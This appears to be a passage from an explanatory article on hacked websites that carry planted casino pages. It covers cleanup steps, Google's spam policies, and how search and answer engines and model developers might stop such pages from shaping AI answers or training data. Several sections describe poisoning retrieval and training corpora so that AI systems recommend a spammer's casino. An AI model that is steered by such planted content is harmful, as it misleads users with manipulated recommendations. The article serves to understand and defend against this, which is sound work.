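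5. **Delete the planted pages.** Their addresses should then return the code 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone"). Monarx's toolkit keeps a list of its own posts on the site, which can help the volunteer find them all.
6. **Ask Google to visit again.** Search Console has tools for hiding the deleted pages and for requesting a new crawl of the repaired ones.
7. **Check what crawlers receive.** Load the old addresses with several user agents, and use Google's URL Inspection tool in case the malware checks IP addresses.

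The volunteer should also check the list of owners in Search Console, because hackers sometimes add themselves to it, according to Google's *#NoHacked 3.0* (2017). If Google has penalised the site, the club can ask for a review after the repair.

It makes little difference whether the server returns 404 or 410 for a removed page. Google's John Mueller called the difference "mostly theoretical" when advising the owner of a small business site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s John Mueller on Cleaning Up Hacked Pages*. A hacker had added thousands of pages to the site, which had fewer than 20 real ones. Its rankings hadn't recovered after the owner removed the hacker's pages, and Mueller said recovery can take a few months.

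Hiding a page from Google's search results is much quicker but only temporary. Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* explains that a request usually takes up to a day and lasts about six months. If Google finds the page is gone, the block ends, and anything that later appears at that address counts as a new page. So if leftover malware restores the casino post, Google can list it again.

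Google advises against blocking a deleted page's address in robots.txt, because a crawler that obeys the block can't visit the address and detect that the page is gone. The volunteer should also avoid hiding pages that the club wants to keep. If an intruder has replaced "About Us" with casino text shown to crawlers, the club should repair the page and request a new crawl.

The removal tool affects only Google's search results, so other search engines may keep listing the page until their own crawlers return. Google also has a separate tool that lets anyone report a search result for a page that no longer exists.

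Even a thorough repair may not last. web.dev cites a study in which 20% of hacked sites were hacked again within a day, so the volunteer should repeat the last step a few days later and again after a few weeks.

### What Google prohibits

Google's spam policies cover hacked pages and most of the practices that resemble them, but each rule has its own conditions.

| Policy | What Google prohibits | A case that probably fits |
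|---|---|---|
| Hacked content | Content that someone places on a site without permission, through a weakness in its security | The lunch club's casino page |
| Expired domain abuse | Buying a lapsed address and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value | Casino pages at the old address of the arts charity NVA |
| Site reputation | Publishing a third party's content on a site mainly because the site already ranks well | A paid "best casinos" page on a clinic's website |
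| User-generated spam | Spam that people add through features meant for visitors' content | PDFs with false phone numbers on a university's upload page |
| Manipulation of AI responses | Trying to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search | A paid campaign to get an invented product into an AI Overview |

Google announced its rule on expired domains in March 2024 (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The rule allows people to buy an expired domain and publish something useful there, so a change of owner alone doesn't prove abuse.

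Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam on 15 May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that this extended existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones. A casino page on a hacked site broke the rules before May, whatever its purpose.

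The new wording is broad, and Google doesn't explain how it distinguishes improving a page from manipulating an AI answer. An honest shop that adds statistics to its pages because chatbots are more likely to cite pages that have them may reasonably wonder whether it is breaking the rule. The rule also applies only to Google Search. ChatGPT could cite NVA's old address in 2025, more than a year after Google banned that kind of reuse, because OpenAI has its own search index and decides what to remove from it.

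### What search and answer engines can do

The simplest remedy is for the search engine to remove the casino page from its index. It should remove only that page, because blocking the whole domain would also hide the hacked lunch club's menus. A small charity might not notice for months that its site had disappeared from search, whereas a big company would soon notice and complain.

An engine can also stop giving the planted page credit for its host's reputation. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This suggests that a respected host helps a planted page in Google, though Google doesn't disclose how much.

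Google already drops this presumption in some cases. If its reviewers find that a site hosts a third party's content mainly for its ranking, Google may treat that section as separate from the rest of the site in results in the European Economic Area. Casino pages in such a section, for example, then compete with other casino pages on their own merits, although the section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals immediately. In results elsewhere, Google may penalise the pages directly.

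An engine could do the same automatically whenever a site's subject changes abruptly, but honest sites change subject too. If the lunch club started publishing advice on gambling addiction, those pages would lose the benefit of the club's good reputation. Google's reviewers can look for named authors and clear editorial responsibility, but a volunteer's website may have neither.

Judging sources only by their type would make the problem with hacked sites worse. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source:

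score = similarity × reliability weight

On a collection of 120 health documents, weighting documents by source reliability raised the share of suitable documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. But the test relied on document labels to identify unreliable sources, and a page planted on a hacked charity's website would still have the charity's label. Suppose charities have a weight of 0.9 and new blogs 0.5. A casino page planted on a charity's website with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.72, while an honest new review blog with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.45. Without the weights, the honest blog would have ranked higher.

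Some services avoid the open web and search only sources that their staff have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that such a service can trust its sources but can't cover every question. It also misses new and small sites until somebody approves them. Excluding whole platforms has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues report that removing user posts stopped the recommendations they had planted but made the research reports worse.

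#### Requiring other sources to agree

An answer engine could recommend a casino only if several independent sites do, so a single hacked page would have no effect. A spammer with access to thousands of hacked sites could still fake that agreement, so the engine would have to count pages that share an affiliate code or other rare features as one source. The rule would most hurt honest new businesses, because nobody has written about them yet.

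Google's AI Overviews may already work a bit like this. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined answers to 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June 2026. In 224 (69%) of the 323 cases where an AI Overview cited a company's ranking of itself, the answer didn't recommend that company. One answer about survey software cited two articles by Pollfish but recommended better-known rivals that Pollfish had also listed.

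Ray, a search-marketing specialist, thinks Google changed how it treats these lists, but she gives no comparable rate from before April, so her figures don show a change. The companies left out were also mostly less well known, and Google might have left them out even if they had never published a list. To find out whether the lists hurt them, she would need to compare them with equally obscure companies that hadn't published any.

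If AI Overviews do favour names that appear all over the web, a hacked page may fail to promote an obscure casino even when it gets cited. It could instead help the famous casinos that the spammer added to make the list believable.

#### Warnings and refusals

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which a model sorts search results before it writes an answer. It can keep a result, keep it but mark it as suspicious, or remove it. The model should normally leave suspicious results out of the answer unless it can't answer without them. This gives an honest but unfamiliar site a better chance of being cited than immediate removal would, though it would still rarely be cited.

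Warnings leave the choice to the user. Ray found one in an AI Overview, which described her industry as "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". The warning may well be good advice, but it also casts doubt on honest newcomers, who have few ways to prove themselves besides claiming expertise.

An engine could check a regulator's list of licensed operators before recommending a casino. This would keep it from recommending unlicensed casinos promoted on planted pages, even when it fails to detect the hack, and would do little harm to new casinos that have a licence. Planted pages could still promote licensed casinos. Refusing to recommend any casino would prevent both problems, but honest review sites would lose their visitors too.

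### Keeping planted pages out of models

Model developers have to act before training. Graf and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, several defences against planted comments, including giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This wouldn't catch the lunch club's page, because a hacked site may have no comment form.

A more promising suggestion for hacked sites is that developers compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. The same comparison could reveal an intruder's edits to an old article. For example, it would show that someone changed a sentence in Chris Brogan's blog post years after publication, and the developer could then train on the older version.

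The casino page has no older version, so the developer would have to compare the whole site over time. If a site had published lunch menus for ten years and then added 50 casino pages in one week, the developer would have good reason to exclude the casino pages but not the menus. Common Crawl's copies would make this comparison possible for many sites, but its crawler doesn't visit every page each time, so a page that is new to the crawler may be years old.

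A history filter would also disadvantage new sites. If a developer accepted only pages from sites with five years of consistent copies, the training data would leave out an honest site launched last year. Checking sudden changes more closely would be fairer than requiring a long history.

#### Why some errors last longer

If the lunch club deletes its casino page on Monday and Google recrawls it on Thursday, Google can drop the page from its index, and later searches should no longer retrieve it. The recommendation may still appear if other sites have copied the page, or if the engine keeps using an old excerpt, as Google did with the invented cat cafe in Portland.

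If a model learned during training to associate the casino with online slots, refreshing the index won't remove the association. It can last until the developer changes or replaces the model, though further training may weaken it. The developer could filter the chatbot's answers to stop it from naming the casino, but the model would still have the association.

Developers reuse old crawls, so a new model could still learn from the archived casino page years after the club removed it from its website. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove the page from the training corpus.

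### Do the countermeasures work?

The best-known sign of progress is a 30% fall in ChatGPT's citations of listicles between December 2025 and January 2026, reported in Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*. Seer tracked about 2 million citations for a fixed set of questions from November to February. It is a marketing agency that sells help with AI search, and its article includes advice on writing lists that still get cited.

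Most of the 30% has little to do with listicles. ChatGPT cited fewer pages of every kind in January:

| | December 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 931,000 | 719,000 | −23% |
| Listicle citations | 160,000 | 111,000 | −31% |
| Listicles' share | 17.2% | 15.5% | −1.7 percentage points |

Even if listicles had kept their December share, ChatGPT would have cited only about 124,000 of them in January, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall. The share recovered to 16.7% in early February. On the same questions, Google's AI Overviews cited listicles about as often as before, or more often.

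Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* also reports that the average number of citations in ChatGPT's answers to questions about brands fell from 4.95 in mid-January 2026 to 2.96 in early March. Citations of almost any type of page would therefore probably have fallen during those weeks, even without any change in how ChatGPT handled spam.

Seer Interactive also counted any page with "best" or "top" in its web address as a listicle. Taken literally, this rule would include a page with "laptop" in its address and miss a ranking whose address contains neither word.

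Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, looked at listicles in which companies rank themselves. He examined 232,000 citations of about 13,000 listicles in six AI systems' answers about software from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% of the citations went to self-promotional lists, with no sustained fall over the 12 weeks. For ChatGPT the figure was 3.6%. These are shares of listicle citations, not of all AI citations as Wells describes them, because his sample contained only listicles. He used the 1,000 most retrieved listicles each week, so he couldn't have detected a fall in the total number. His employer, Peec AI, sells software for tracking AI citations.

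The latest comparison, Growth Memo's *Has Google demoted listicles*, covers ordinary Google results instead of AI answers. It used 2,400 searches from January and August 2026. Listicles ranked first in about 19–20% of searches in January and 15–16% in August. The newsletter's author, who sells marketing advice to subscribers, couldn't connect the fall to self-promotion. He found that 62% of listicles by software companies and other vendors had gained estimated traffic since January, but he seems to have taken them from the August results, which would exclude lists Google had already removed.

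Google told Phan Nay in April 2026 that it had "robust protections" and had acted against low-quality lists that promote certain brands. It gave no figures for how many such lists still reached its AI answers. The fall in Google's ordinary results fits this claim, but Google changes its rankings for many reasons.

#### Fewer listicles doesn't mean fewer hacked sites

None of these measurements counted citations of hacked sites, which could rise even as listicle citations fall. For example, if ChatGPT cited 1,000 listicles in December, 10 of them on hacked sites, and 700 in January, 12 of them on hacked sites, listicle citations would have fallen by 30% while citations of hacked sites rose by 20%.

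More effective filters against self-promotion could give a casino more reason to use somebody else's site. Wells identified self-promotional lists by checking whether a website's name matched a brand it recommended. A filter that worked the same way would catch a casino that ranks itself first on its own site, but it would miss the page planted on the lunch club's site, because the club doesn't own a casino.

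The pages cited in place of listicles aren't necessarily safer. In Seer Interactive's data, Wikipedia's share of citations rose from 3.6% to 5.9%, and Reddit's nearly tripled. Outsiders can write on both sites without hacking them, although Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators remove some of these contributions.

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have measured whether any of these countermeasures reduces AI citations of hacked sites. Researchers could find sites whose owners have confirmed a hack and are about to remove the planted page, then ask several answer engines the same casino questions every day before and after the removal. They would record how long each engine keeps citing the page and how long it keeps recommending the casino. Similar planted pages that are still online would be the comparison, since an engine might stop citing a page for other reasons. The researchers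 would have to warn those sites' owners immediately, so the comparison could last only until the owners removed their pages too.
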